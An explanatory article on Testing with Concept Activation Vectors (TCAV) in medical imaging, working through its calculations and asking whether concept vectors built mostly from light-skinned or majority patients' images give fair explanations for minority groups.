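# TCAV in medical imaging: do concepts defined by some patients' images explain a model fairly for others?

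## What is TCAV, and why might it matter whose images define a concept?

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) is a method for checking whether a trained image classifier relies on a concept people have a word for, such as stripes on an animal or redness on skin. A user supplies example images of the concept, and the method measures how strongly the classifier's output responds to it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They tried it on everyday photographs and on one medical task, grading diabetic retinopathy (a treatable disease that threatens sight) from photographs of the retina. Other researchers have since applied it to images of the gut and to slides of breast tissue.

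In medicine, the example images come from patients, and a collection can hold far more images of some kinds of patient than of others. A concept such as redness may then be defined mostly by images of light-skinned people. It is unclear whether the resulting measurement still describes how the classifier handles images of everyone else.

### From a picture to a class output

The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which receive a photograph or scan as a grid of numbers recording the brightness and colour of each pixel. They process these numbers in layers, each of which applies a fixed calculation to the numbers from the layer before it. The numbers that a layer produces for an image are that image's activations at that layer. There can be thousands of them, and together they can be pictured as the coordinates of a single point in a space of many dimensions, where each image has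 its own position. The final layer produces one number per class, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest number.

Training adjusts the recipes over many labelled images until the outputs mostly match the labels. Nobody chooses what the layers in between respond to, but Kim and colleagues found some patterns in the networks they examined. Simple concepts such as colours were easy to detect from the activations of any layer, while people and objects were easier to detect in later layers.

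High accuracy doesn't show which features a network relies on. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify images of the gut as "normal" or "abnormal". It correctly classified 95% of the held-out test images and 88% of a second test set drawn from other collections. In preliminary experiments, however, the model had reacted to black corners and bright reflections, so the researchers cropped the images and evened out their contrast. Such a feature, which predicts the label in the data but isn't a sign of the disease, is called a shortcut.

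One remedy is to build a model whose intermediate steps people can read. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts named concepts, such as "plaque present", and then bases its diagnosis on them. The other remedy is to analyse a trained model without changing it, as TCAV does, so a hospital that already has a well-performing model need not retrain it. However, the explanation is then a separate calculation, which can misdescribe how the model works even when the model's diagnosis is correct.

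The user also needs access to the model's activations, which rules out commercial systems offered only as an online service. For this reason, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) had to use openly available models in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, which extends the idea of concept vectors to models that take both images and text.

### Heat maps and concepts

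The best-known way to explain a model after training is the heat map, or saliency map. Software estimates how much each part of the image influences the class output and shows strong influence in hot colours. *A brief review of some artificial intelligence methods in nephrology* (2025) suggests that such maps might point pathologists to parts of a biopsy whose importance they had not recognised.

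A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a classifier, but not which property of that part mattered. If a classifier calls a red, scaly patch of skin abnormal and the map highlights the patch, the dermatologist still cannot tell whether the colour, the scaly texture or the sharp border mattered. Janizek and colleagues add that some properties, such as an image's overall brightness, have no location at all. Each map also covers a single image, so anyone who wants to know how the model handles a whole class has to look through many maps and form an impression.

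Those impressions can be poor. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, then tested the networks on uncaptioned pictures to work out whether the picture or the caption had mattered more. They showed heat maps to 50 online workers and asked them to rate how important the picture and the caption had been. The workers' ratings were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and the workers were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The test used laypeople, an artificial task and two kinds of heat map, and was run by the inventors of a rival method, so it is probably weak evidence about radiologists. But *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) warns that clinicians may infer a mechanism from a map that reflects only a correlation, especially when the map agrees with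 their intuition.

TCAV explains a model's output using concepts that clinicians already use. A dermatologist can ask how much redness mattered when the model called a set of images abnormal. The answer is a score between 0 and 1, which is the share of those images for which a small push of the activations towards "redness" would raise the output for "abnormal". In the retinopathy study, Kim and colleagues tested a model that graded the disease from 0 to 4, using eye doctors' concepts such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina). For the most severe grade, the concepts that doctors associate with it scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. For grade 1, a kind of aneurysm typical of a higher grade also scored fairly high. This fitted the model's frequent error of grading mild cases as moderate, and the doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to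 tell the model to give this sign less weight. A heat map could have marked the aneurysms, but it would not have named them or summed up their effect over all the mild cases.

Heat maps still have some advantages. The method of Janizek and colleagues failed on concepts of position, such as left versus right, which heat maps handle well. Of the five gastroenterologists Storås and colleagues consulted, three liked the TCAV scores and two did not, and one complained that they gave too little information.

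A more serious problem in the same gut study was that TCAV missed the model's response to instruments. TCAV gave the concept "polyp" a score of 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones, as it should, but found no significant effect for the concept "instrument". Yet when the researchers pasted instruments into images that had none, the model's accuracy on the abnormal images fell from 94% to 78%. Storås and colleagues cite earlier work in which an incomplete or skewed estimate of a concept's direction made TCAV's results misleading. They did not trace their own result to the choice of example images, but it shows that a TCAV score can be wrong about a model that performs well.

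### The images a user supplies

A user of TCAV needs a set of images that show the concept and a set of comparison images. For the concept "polyp", Storås and colleagues used 45 gut images with polyps and 45 without. They made 20 such pairs of sets, with the same number of images containing instruments in both sets of a pair, so that the "polyp" concept would not accidentally include instruments. Comparison images can also be chosen at random. *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* (2021) describes concept patches for concepts such as "high-grade carcinoma", cut from regions that pathologists had marked on 45 tissue slides, with random patches from the whole dataset as the control.

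The software uses the activations of the two sets to find the direction that leads from the comparison images towards the concept images, called the concept activation vector (CAV). The calculation doesn't use the word "polyp", so the concept is whatever distinguishes the concept images from the comparison images. If every picture of redness happened to show a forearm, the vector might partly represent forearms. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they built a vector from pictures of "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three pictures closest to "CEO" showed pinstripes, presumably because of the suits in the example pictures. They proposed such sorting as a way to reveal biases in the examples.

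Much of TCAV's appeal is that users can define any concept with a few dozen pictures. Kim and colleagues got a sensible result from 30 pictures per concept, which they found with a search engine. Suitable pictures are harder to find in medicine. The Alan Turing Institute's short guide, *Concept Activation Vectors*, lists the need for clear examples and counterexamples as one of the method's limitations, particularly for subjective concepts. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (2026) suggests that this need may be one reason researchers have made little use of concept-based explanations in medical imaging. Users who are short of pictures will tend to take what an existing collection offers, whatever its mix of patients.

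### Redness, skin tone and patient groups

Redness shows why it might matter whose images define a concept. Redness, or erythema, comes from increased blood flow in the skin's small vessels. Skin Health Info, a website for patients, calls the word "redness" misleading because the change can look pink, red, purple or just slightly darker, depending on the person's skin tone and the disease. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* that dark pigment reduces the contrast between red and green that makes erythema visible, and often masks the redness itself. Clinicians who rely on redness as the classic sign of inflammation may misjudge patients with darker skin, according to *Diagnostic Disparities in Erythema Visibility* (2025). A set of "redness" images from light-skinned patients would contain few of erythema's other appearances.

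To study such differences, researchers sort images into patient groups, for instance by sex, age or skin tone. For skin tone they mostly use the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very light skin that always burns in the sun) to type VI (deeply pigmented skin that never does). The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in 1975 to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. The first version covered only white skin, and types V and VI were added later, so the scale is a rough measure of colour. Li and colleagues used it to divide SkinCon, a public collection of skin photographs labelled for the presence or absence of dermatology concepts. They counted 1,524 images of light skin (types I and II), 1,198 of types III and IV, and 424 of dark skin (types V and VI). Light-skinned patients are therefore the majority group and dark-skinned patients the minority group by number of images,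 whatever their shares of the population. A random sample of 45 images from the collection would include about six of dark skin.

Models can treat such groups differently without anyone intending it. Janizek and colleagues describe a case in which researchers asked a commercial model to tell malignant from benign skin lesions. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt made the model more accurate for patients with skin types V and VI and less accurate for those with types I and II. Accuracy figures show this shift but not its cause, which is a reason to want explanations that hold for each group.

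An odds ratio compares how common something is in two groups. The odds of a label are the number of images that have it divided by the number that do not. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, so 1 means no difference. Among SkinCon images of the same disease, Li and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.17 for the label "erythema" (redness) on dark skin compared with light skin. If annotators had marked erythema on half of the light-skin images of some disease, that ratio would mean they had marked it on about 15% of the dark-skin images. Li and colleagues could not confirm the reason, but they think annotators most likely could not see the redness on dark skin.

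The other statistic, AUC (area under the curve), measures how well a score separates two kinds of image. It is the chance that a random image of one kind scores higher than a random image of the other, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Li and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty could identify images on which annotators might have missed erythema. The AUC was 0.48, no better than chance, while guessing from the name of the disease alone reached 0.72. They studied concept labels and a model trained on them, but did not test TCAV.

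### The claim

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) raise a concern about TCAV's fairness in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications on whether explanations, as distinct from the decisions they explain, treat groups of people alike. They write that fairness depends on whether the concepts are representative of all groups and meaningful for them. They give the example of medical imaging, where concepts defined from majority-population images "may produce less meaningful activation vectors for minority patients" if those patients' physiology differs from that in the examples.

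Popoola and Sheppard offer this as a possibility and cite no experiment for it. They name no model, dataset or particular concept, and their later discussion of healthcare covers other matters, such as whether patients can understand an explanation. Their wording also needs some interpretation, because TCAV does not normally compute a separate vector for each patient. The natural reading is that a single vector, built from the majority group's images, captures less of the concept when used to measure how the model responds to images of the minority group.

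For that to be true, the concept's direction in the model's activations would have to differ between minority patients and the patients who supplied the images by enough to change the minority group's TCAV score. The change would also have to come from the choice of images. If the model really does respond less to redness on dark skin, a lower score there accurately reflects an unfair model.

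## How does TCAV calculate a model's sensitivity to a concept?

TCAV uses concept images in only one step, fitting the concept activation vector (CAV). The later steps use only that vector, the trained model and images of the class under study. So if concept images from one patient group distort the score for another group, they can only do so through the vector.

Kim and colleagues presented the method in its current form at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2018. In an earlier draft, *TCAV*, Kim, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) fitted the vector in the same way but measured sensitivity more crudely.

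### Fitting the vector

The user collects concept images and comparison images and picks one layer of the network, $l$. Kim and colleagues used 30 to 500 pictures per concept, often with an equal number of random pictures for comparison. They limited the number to imitate users who can't collect many. In the photo classifiers they studied, a concept's effect depended on the layer. The concept "striped" affected the output for "zebra" in the earlier layers, whereas concepts of race affected the output for "ping-pong ball" more strongly near the end of the network.

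The software runs each image $x$ through the network as far as layer $l$ and records that layer's activations, $f_l(x)$. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the concept images from those of the comparison images. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The points where the total equals the threshold form a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two activations and a plane if there are three. The weights form a vector that is at right angles to this boundary (its "normal") and points towards the concept images. This vector is the CAV, $v_C^l$ for a concept $C$.

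TCAV works with several kinds of linear classifier. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, compared the common ones and found that they produce very similar vectors. The simplest subtracts the average activations for the comparison images from the average for the concept images.

In an invented example, a layer has only two activations, and a user wants a vector for redness. Three images of red skin have the activations (4, 4), (5, 3) and (6, 5), which average (5, 4). Three comparison images have (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0), which average (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 3), a vector of length 5. Dividing it by 5 gives (0.8, 0.6), which has the same direction and length 1. In this layer, "redder" means adding 0.8 to the first activation for every 0.6 added to the second. The subtraction removes whatever the two sets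 have in common on average but keeps every average difference between them, including any unrelated to redness.

The fitting step produces a vector even when the "concept" is meaningless. A layer can have thousands of activations, and when there are more activations than images, a flat boundary can separate almost any two sets of images, even random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore measured CAV accuracy on held-out images, a third as many as they used for training. If the classifier can separate those too, the layer probably carries information about the concept.

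*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes CAV accuracy, which shows whether the network encodes a concept, from sensitivity, which shows whether the concept affects the prediction. A network might encode skin tone almost perfectly in some layer even if skin tone has no effect on its diagnosis.

### From the vector to a score

For the next step the user needs images of the class in question, for example skin images with the label "abnormal". The software works out how the class output for each image would change if its activations moved a tiny distance $\epsilon$ along the CAV. Let $a$ stand for the image's activations at layer $l$, $v$ for the CAV, and $h$ for the part of the network after layer $l$, which turns activations into the class output. The conceptual sensitivity of the image is then

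$$S = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(a + \epsilon v) - h(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, a list with one number per activation. Each number is the rate at which the class output changes as that activation rises. The dot means to multiply the matching numbers of the two lists and add the results.

If the gradient for an image is (2, 1), its sensitivity to the invented redness vector is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. A step of 0.01 towards redness would raise the output for "abnormal" by about 0.022. The gradient usually differs from image to image, because the later layers are not linear, so the same push can raise the output for one image and lower it for another. Five abnormal images might give these results:

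| Image | Gradient | Sensitivity to redness | Above 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.2 | yes |
| B | (1, −1) | 0.2 | yes |
| C | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 | yes |
| D | (−1, 1) | −0.2 | no |
| E | (1, 0.5) | 1.1 | yes |

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a sensitivity above 0:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of images in the class with } S > 0}{\text{number of images in the class}}$$

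Here it is 4 out of 5, or 0.8.

Schnoor and colleagues point out that a score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect, while a score near 0 means it mostly counts against the class. However, a concept to which the output doesn't respond at all would also score 0, because TCAV counts only sensitivities above 0.

In the 2017 draft, Kim and colleagues added the whole CAV to an image's activations, ran the rest of the network and counted the images for which the probability of the class rose. They called this "a bit ad-hoc", since the length of the vector can depend on the details of the training. The current method avoids this problem by using the derivative, which measures the effect of a tiny step along the CAV. Changing the vector's length doesn't change the sign of $S$.

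A derivative measures only the effect of a very small change in an image's activations, so TCAV can miss a concept that takes effect only after a large one. This is one possible reason why Storås and colleagues found no significant score for "instrument" in their gut model, even though pasting whole instruments into the images lowered its accuracy a lot.

### Only the sign counts

The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so image B counts as much as image A, although its sensitivity is eleven times smaller. If all five sensitivities were a thousand times smaller, the score would still be 0.8. But a slight change in B's gradient, from (1, −1) to (1, −1.4), would change its sensitivity from 0.2 to −0.04 and lower the score from 0.8 to 0.6.

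Because the TCAV score counts only whether each sensitivity is positive, not how large it is, it can hide a difference between patient groups or exaggerate one. A model could respond to redness ten times as strongly on light skin as on dark skin and still have a score of 1 for both groups. If its sensitivities were instead just above zero for one group and just below zero for the other, the scores would be 1 and 0, even though the model responds to redness almost identically in both groups.

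Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that one could take the size of $S$ into account. One reason to leave it out is that the size depends on the scale of the layer's activations and on the length of the vector, so signs can be compared directly across layers but sizes cannot.

Schnoor and colleagues nevertheless call the jump at zero a "fundamental flaw", partly because it can keep the score unstable even after the vector has stabilized. They replace each image's value of 0 or 1 with a graded one, $\Phi(\alpha S)$. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises. With $\alpha$ = 1, the five images in the table would contribute about 0.99, 0.58, 0.54, 0.42 and 0.86. Their average is 0.68, compared with the original score of 0.8.

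Schnoor and colleagues recommend a separate $\alpha$ for each image, based on how much the sensitivity for that image varies when the software re-estimates the concept vector. Under their assumptions, each image's vote is then the probability that its true sensitivity is positive. They tested this on photographs of birds. Most medical results still use the plain count of signs.

### The significance test

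Since a classifier can separate even random sets of images, a high score could be due to the particular comparison images chosen. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by training the CAV many times, typically 500, with the same concept images but a new random set of comparison images each time. Each CAV gives its own TCAV score. If the concept has no consistent relation to the class, the scores should scatter around 0.5, because a random direction is as likely as its opposite, and if one scores 0.9, the other scores 0.1.

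A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5 in either direction by more than chance would explain. For $s$ training runs, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\text{average score} - 0.5}{\text{standard deviation of the scores} / \sqrt{s}}$$

A large $t$, positive or negative, corresponds to a small p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this big if the true average were 0.5. Kim and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, because running more tests makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. They divided by two, which would lower a threshold of 0.05 to 0.025.

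In their conference talk, Kim and colleagues described a slightly different check, and so do Mucsányi and colleagues. It compares the concept's scores with those of vectors for random "concepts" instead of with a fixed 0.5. Both checks are meant to discard vectors whose scores look like chance. In one layer of a photo classifier, for instance, the concept "dotted" had a high score for "zebra", but the test eliminated it. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

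A score can be statistically significant even if it is only slightly above 0.5. Suppose the average score over 500 runs is 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then $t$ is about 3.4 and the p-value is below 0.001, although the concept raises the class output for only 53% of the images on average. *E-TCAV* (2026), a variant of the method, uses 30 vectors per concept and a significance threshold of 0.05. With 30 runs, the same average and standard deviation would give a $t$ of only 0.8, which is not significant. Which concepts count as significant therefore depends partly on how many times the user repeats the training.

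The test can rule out a vector that changes direction with each new set of comparison images, but not one that is stable and wrong, because all 500 runs use the same concept images. If every image of redness shows light skin and the comparison images show a mixture of skin tones, each of the 500 classifiers can use lightness as well as redness to tell the sets apart. The 500 vectors then share the same error, so their scores agree. More runs would only make the result look more certain. Drawing new concept images for every run wouldn't help much either, unless some came from other patients.

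### Relative vectors

The comparison images can show another concept instead of being random. A user who wants to know which of two concepts matters more can train the classifier to separate images of concept $C$ from images of concept $D$. The result is a relative CAV, $v_{C,D}^l$, which points from $D$ towards $C$. With three or more concepts, Kim and colleagues train the classifier to separate the images of each concept from those of all the others combined.

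They used relative vectors to look for biases in two public photo classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Red and green were both important for "fire engine", which Mucsányi and colleagues interpret as a bias towards countries whose fire engines are those colours. The concepts "East Asian" and "African" were important for "ping-pong ball", presumably because of who was playing in the training pictures. For "dumbbell", the concept "arms" mattered more than the other concepts it was compared with. Other researchers had already found that pictures generated to activate the network's "dumbbell" output showed an arm holding the weight, which gives this result some independent support.

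A relative score describes only the difference between two concepts. Suppose a shift towards redness changes the output for "abnormal" by −1, and an equal shift towards brown pigmentation changes it by −3. Going from pigmentation to redness then changes the output by +2. This positive sensitivity would make redness seem to favour "abnormal", although redness lowers the output, just by less than pigmentation does. The same redness images could also score high when compared with one concept and low when compared with another.

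### A test with a known answer

An explanation of a network is hard to check when nobody knows what the network relies on. To address this in the founding paper of 2018, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on versions of a dataset of captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. The versions differed in how often the caption was wrong. In the cleanest version, a picture of a cab always carried the word "cab". In a version with 30% noise, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the right caption in 30% of the pictures. A network could learn the class from the picture, the caption or both.

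The researchers tested the network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network could evidently recognise the object itself, but if accuracy collapsed, the network had depended on the caption. They then fitted one CAV for the picture, using images of the class, and another for the caption, using images in which they had kept the caption and randomly shuffled all the other pixels.

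The TCAV scores closely followed accuracy. By both measures, the picture mattered more than the caption for cabs at every noise level. For cucumbers, the balance shifted between networks. As the captions became less reliable, accuracy on cucumber images without captions rose, and so did the TCAV score for the picture.

For comparison, the researchers tested heat maps with 50 online workers. They used only the networks with 0% and 100% noise, and two ways of making the maps. Each worker judged a single network in six rounds, one for each combination of class and map type. In each round, the worker saw four images with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

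Overall, the workers did barely better than guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or picked the wrong concept. Whenever one type of map led them to the right answer, the other type did not.

The experiment is good evidence that TCAV can track what a network relies on, but the comparison with heat maps is uneven. Fifty people had to interpret the maps, whereas the researchers read the TCAV scores directly. A fair comparison would have had people interpret the scores too. The known answer is also only approximate, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because a network that performs well without captions may still use them when they are present. Finally, the concepts were very clean, and the picture vector for cabs came from the same kind of cab pictures that the researchers then tested. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when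 concept images differ systematically from the images under study.

### Diabetic retinopathy

The other main piece of evidence in the 2018 paper was the retinopathy study. Kim and colleagues gave the grading model's accuracy as 85%. For grade 4, the most severe, they tested four signs:

- scars from laser treatment of the retina
- bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel that fills the eye
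- newly grown blood vessels or fibrous tissue
- veins with a beaded shape

A medical expert had marked which signs belong to grade 4, and only the one that doesn't belong scored low. The researchers took this to suggest that where the model was accurate, it matched doctors' judgment. Read strictly, the low score suggests that the sign counted against grade 4 rather than being irrelevant to it, which would make sense for a sign of a milder stage.

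At grade 1, where the model was less accurate, microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did a kind of aneurysm more common at grade 2. Kim and colleagues linked this to the model's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate.

The score for grade 1 doesn't establish this connection. It measures what raises the output for grade 1, and a sign that raises this output doesn't by itself push a mild case into grade 2. The aneurysms may have raised the outputs for both grades and lowered the output for "no disease". Measuring the sensitivity of the grade 2 output to aneurysms on the same mild cases would have been a more direct check, and removing the aneurysms from some images and grading them again would have been better still.

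The choice of example images could also have contributed. Since this kind of aneurysm is more common at grade 2, example images of it will tend to include many moderately diseased eyes. The vector may then have captured other features of moderate disease along with the aneurysms, and the significance test would not have detected this. Kim and colleagues also reported a single score for each sign and grade for all patients together, so their results can't show whether the signs worked equally well for different groups.

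## What would make a TCAV explanation unfair to a group of patients?

The vector for redness is the same for every patient, but it could be less meaningful for some of them in three ways. The classifier used to find it may be bad at recognising redness in their images. The vector may point in a different direction from the one their own images would give. Or the TCAV score for the group may not match how the model responds to redness in those patients. Each can happen without the others, but only a wrong score makes the explanation unfair.

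### Recognition, direction and score

CAV accuracy for a group is the share of its held-out images that the linear classifier correctly sorts as having or lacking the concept. To measure it for redness on dark skin, a researcher needs correctly labeled images of dark skin with and without redness, preferably in equal numbers so that guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The vector can point the right way even when accuracy is low. In the earlier invented example, the redness vector was (0.8, 0.6). The red images have an average total of 6.4 and the comparison images 1.4, so a threshold halfway between them is 3.9. Suppose that dark-skin images follow the same pattern, but with all activations higher by (3, 2), whether or not the skin is red. Every total then rises by 3.6, and the classifier labels all the comparison images as red. Accuracy for this group drops to 50%, but the direction from non-red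 to red skin is unchanged. TCAV uses only the direction, not the threshold, so its scores wouldn't suffer. The AUC is the better measure here because it depends only on how the totals rank the images, and it is still 1.

To compare directions, a researcher can fit one vector $v$ on the majority group's images and another, $w$, on the minority group's, and calculate their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

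The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It needs a baseline because, as Wenkmann and Garreau point out, different random comparison images give different vectors even for the same model and concept. Comparing two vectors fitted on separate samples from one group provides that baseline. A difference between groups is meaningful only if it is larger than the difference within a group.

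Even then, you can't tell from the cosine how much the score will change. Suppose the five "abnormal" images in the earlier table show dark skin, and that dark-skin examples of redness would give the vector (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0.8, 0.6). The cosine similarity is high, at 0.96, but the sensitivities become 2.0, −0.2, −0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, so three of the five change sign and the score falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If all five images had the gradient of image A, (2, 1), the score would stay at 1 even for a worse match such as (0, 1), with a cosine of 0.6.

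A group's TCAV score is the ordinary score calculated only on that group's images of the class. This is a normal use of the method, which Kim and colleagues intended for sets of examples as well as whole classes. The derivative is correct for whatever direction the vector has, so any mistake lies in calling that direction "redness".

Finding the mistake takes some independent measure of the model's response. One option is to change the concept in the images themselves and watch the output, as Storås and colleagues did when they pasted instruments into pictures of the gut. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes a variation on TCAV, the Causal Concept Effect, that works on this principle. Let $R_g$ be the share of group $g$'s images for which adding redness raises the output for "abnormal". The error for the group is then

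$$e_g = \text{TCAV}_g - R_g$$

An edit is a large change and a derivative describes a tiny one, so the error will rarely be exactly zero for anyone. The explanation is unfair if the error is clearly larger, in either direction, for one group than for another. If a vector is equally misleading for every group, the explanation is bad but not unfair. The error is also harder to measure than it looks from the formula, because the person editing the photographs must know what erythema looks like on dark skin.

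### An unfair model or an unfair explanation

If adding redness raises the output for "abnormal" in 90% of light-skin images but only 30% of dark-skin images, TCAV scores of 0.90 and 0.30 accurately describe an unfair model. If redness raised the output in 90% of images in both groups, a score of 0.30 for dark-skin images would be wrong, and the explanation would be unfair even though the model was not. Arguably the most dangerous case is a score of 0.90 for a group in which redness has little effect on the output, because the hospital would have no reason to investigate further.

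*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction between explanations that accurately show a model's unfairness and explanations that work equally well for all groups. It describes a hypothetical diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant details such as the hospital's name. The model's explanations reveal this for men but wrongly cite fever and heart rate for women. Doctors learn to distrust the model for male patients but keep trusting it for female ones, so women receive more wrong diagnoses.

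A gap between TCAV scores is a poor guide to how unfair a model is. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) tested TCAV on photographs of doctors and nurses, not on medical images. They trained five networks with different mixtures of men and women in each profession and compared the scores for the concepts "man" and "woman". In one network, accuracy differed between the sexes by 3.7 percentage points and the TCAV scores by 37.5. In another, accuracy differed by 25.9 points and the scores by 34.5. Tong and Kagal also noticed that most people in their concept images were white. They attributed raised scores in a second task, on volleyball and basketball players, to this imbalance, because the vectors were in effect measuring race as well as gender.

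An overall score can hide a group altogether. Take 900 majority patients with a score of 0.90 and 100 minority patients with a score of 0.30, with one image each. The overall score is

$$\frac{900 \times 0.90 + 100 \times 0.30}{1000} = 0.84$$

The overall score is close to the majority's score and would easily pass a significance test against 0.5. Yet for most of the minority patients, the concept doesn't raise the class output. Even if the minority's score were 0, the overall score would still be 0.81.

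### Equal explanations for comparable patients

Popoola and Sheppard propose a general definition of a fair explanation, which they call conditional invariance. Let $E(X)$ be the explanation for a person with data $X$, $X_{\text{rel}}$ the features relevant to the task, and $A$ a protected attribute such as race. The explanation is fair if, for all groups $a$ and $b$ and all values $x$ of the relevant features,

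$$P(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = a) = P(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = b)$$

In words, among people who are alike in everything relevant, the explanations must follow the same distribution in every group.

TCAV fits this definition badly because it scores a whole class, not individual patients. If $E(X)$ is the overall score, every patient in the example above has the same explanation, 0.84, so the equation holds automatically even though that score hid the minority group. The definition tests fairness only if $E(X)$ can vary from image to image, for example by recording whether the conceptual sensitivity is positive. It then requires equal group TCAV scores among comparable patients.

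It is hard to establish that images are "comparable". Popoola and Sheppard exclude the protected attribute and its proxies from the relevant features, but no photograph shows erythema without also showing skin tone. Researchers can instead match images by disease, severity and part of the body, though dividing SkinCon's 424 images of dark skin this way would soon leave few in each group.

Invariance also doesn't measure accuracy. If a model ignores redness on dark skin, a TCAV score that correctly shows this violates the definition, but a useless vector that gives random signs for everyone satisfies it. A violation therefore shows that something is wrong with the model or the explanation, but not which.

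Explanations that look alike across patient groups may still be wrong. Djoumessi and Berens (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy and compared five ethnic groups. The network detected 77% of the diseased eyes among patients of Indian origin but only 54% among Caucasian patients. The groups' average retinal heat maps were nevertheless much alike, with similarities of 0.85 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. They stayed fairly similar when the researchers compared only patients with the same grade of disease, which comes close to testing conditional invariance. But the study didn't test whether the maps marked what the network used. It also left out misclassified images, so the maps don't show why the network missed more diseased eyes in some groups.

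### What access to the activations changes

Popoola and Sheppard also argue that no method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the model reasons the same way about every group. In their proof, they imagine a model that behaves like a fair model on the cases an auditor will try and like an unfair one on all other cases. The auditor's software gets the same outputs as it would from a fair model, so it produces the same explanations. They conclude that post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training, are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness".

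This conclusion is broader than the proof supports. TCAV is a post-hoc method, but it uses activations and gradients, so two models with identical outputs can have different TCAV scores. Even within one network, the scores can vary with the layer the user picks. TCAV might therefore expose some disguised models that would fool a method without access to activations and gradients.

TCAV wouldn't expose every unfair model. A developer could build a network with a fair part, an unfair part and a switch that silences the unfair part on the auditor's images. The unfair part would then contribute nothing to the activations or gradients that TCAV uses, and the scores would match those of the fair part alone. Examining the network's weights might reveal the switch, but TCAV doesn't do that. *Concept activation vectors: a unifying view and adversarial attacks* (2025) presents an attack aimed at TCAV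 specifically. Deliberate deception is probably not the main worry in a hospital, but an honest audit with hardly any dark-skinned patients has much the same weakness, because its scores don't establish how the model treats people who aren't in the images.

Access to activations doesn't solve the problem of comparison either. Conditional invariance concerns what a patient's explanation would be if only the protected attribute were different, but the data show each patient with only one skin tone. Popoola and Sheppard accept that inspecting a model's internals offers stronger guarantees, but add that it still can't fully answer the question without causal assumptions.

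### Do other explanation methods fail some groups more?

In *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020), Begley, Schwedes and colleagues developed a way to divide a model's unfairness among its input features and tested it on data about income and reoffending. Popoola and Sheppard write that Begley and colleagues found explanations of healthcare predictions to be less faithful and less stable for minority patients, but the paper reports no such finding, and its experiments involved no patients.

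*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence, though it uses tables of data instead of images. It studies methods that imitate a complex model with a simpler one, and defines fidelity as how accurately the simpler model reproduces the complex model's predictions. One of these methods, LIME, fits a simple model around each prediction. Its fidelity for the worst-served group was 0.1 to 21.4 percentage points below the average. The largest gap was for a neural network that predicted whether law students of five racial groups would pass the bar exam. With simple models that imitated the whole network at once, the gap ranged from 0 to 13.5 points.

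The shortfall was smaller in the medical data. Among 21,139 intensive-care patients, compared by sex, it was never more than 1.2 points, although a measure based on ranking differed between the sexes by up to 8.1. Across the four datasets, the minority group was not always the worst served. Training fairer models reduced most of the gaps but did not remove them.

Dai and colleagues tested six methods on three other tabular datasets and found a significant difference between groups in 18.5% of 162 tests, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Eleven of the 30 significant differences were in how many features an explanation used, and they acknowledge that such a difference may accurately reflect the model. The results also depend on the measure used. Balagopalan and colleagues found no gap for the SHAP method when it used all the features, while Dai and colleagues found differences in 29.6%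 of their SHAP tests.

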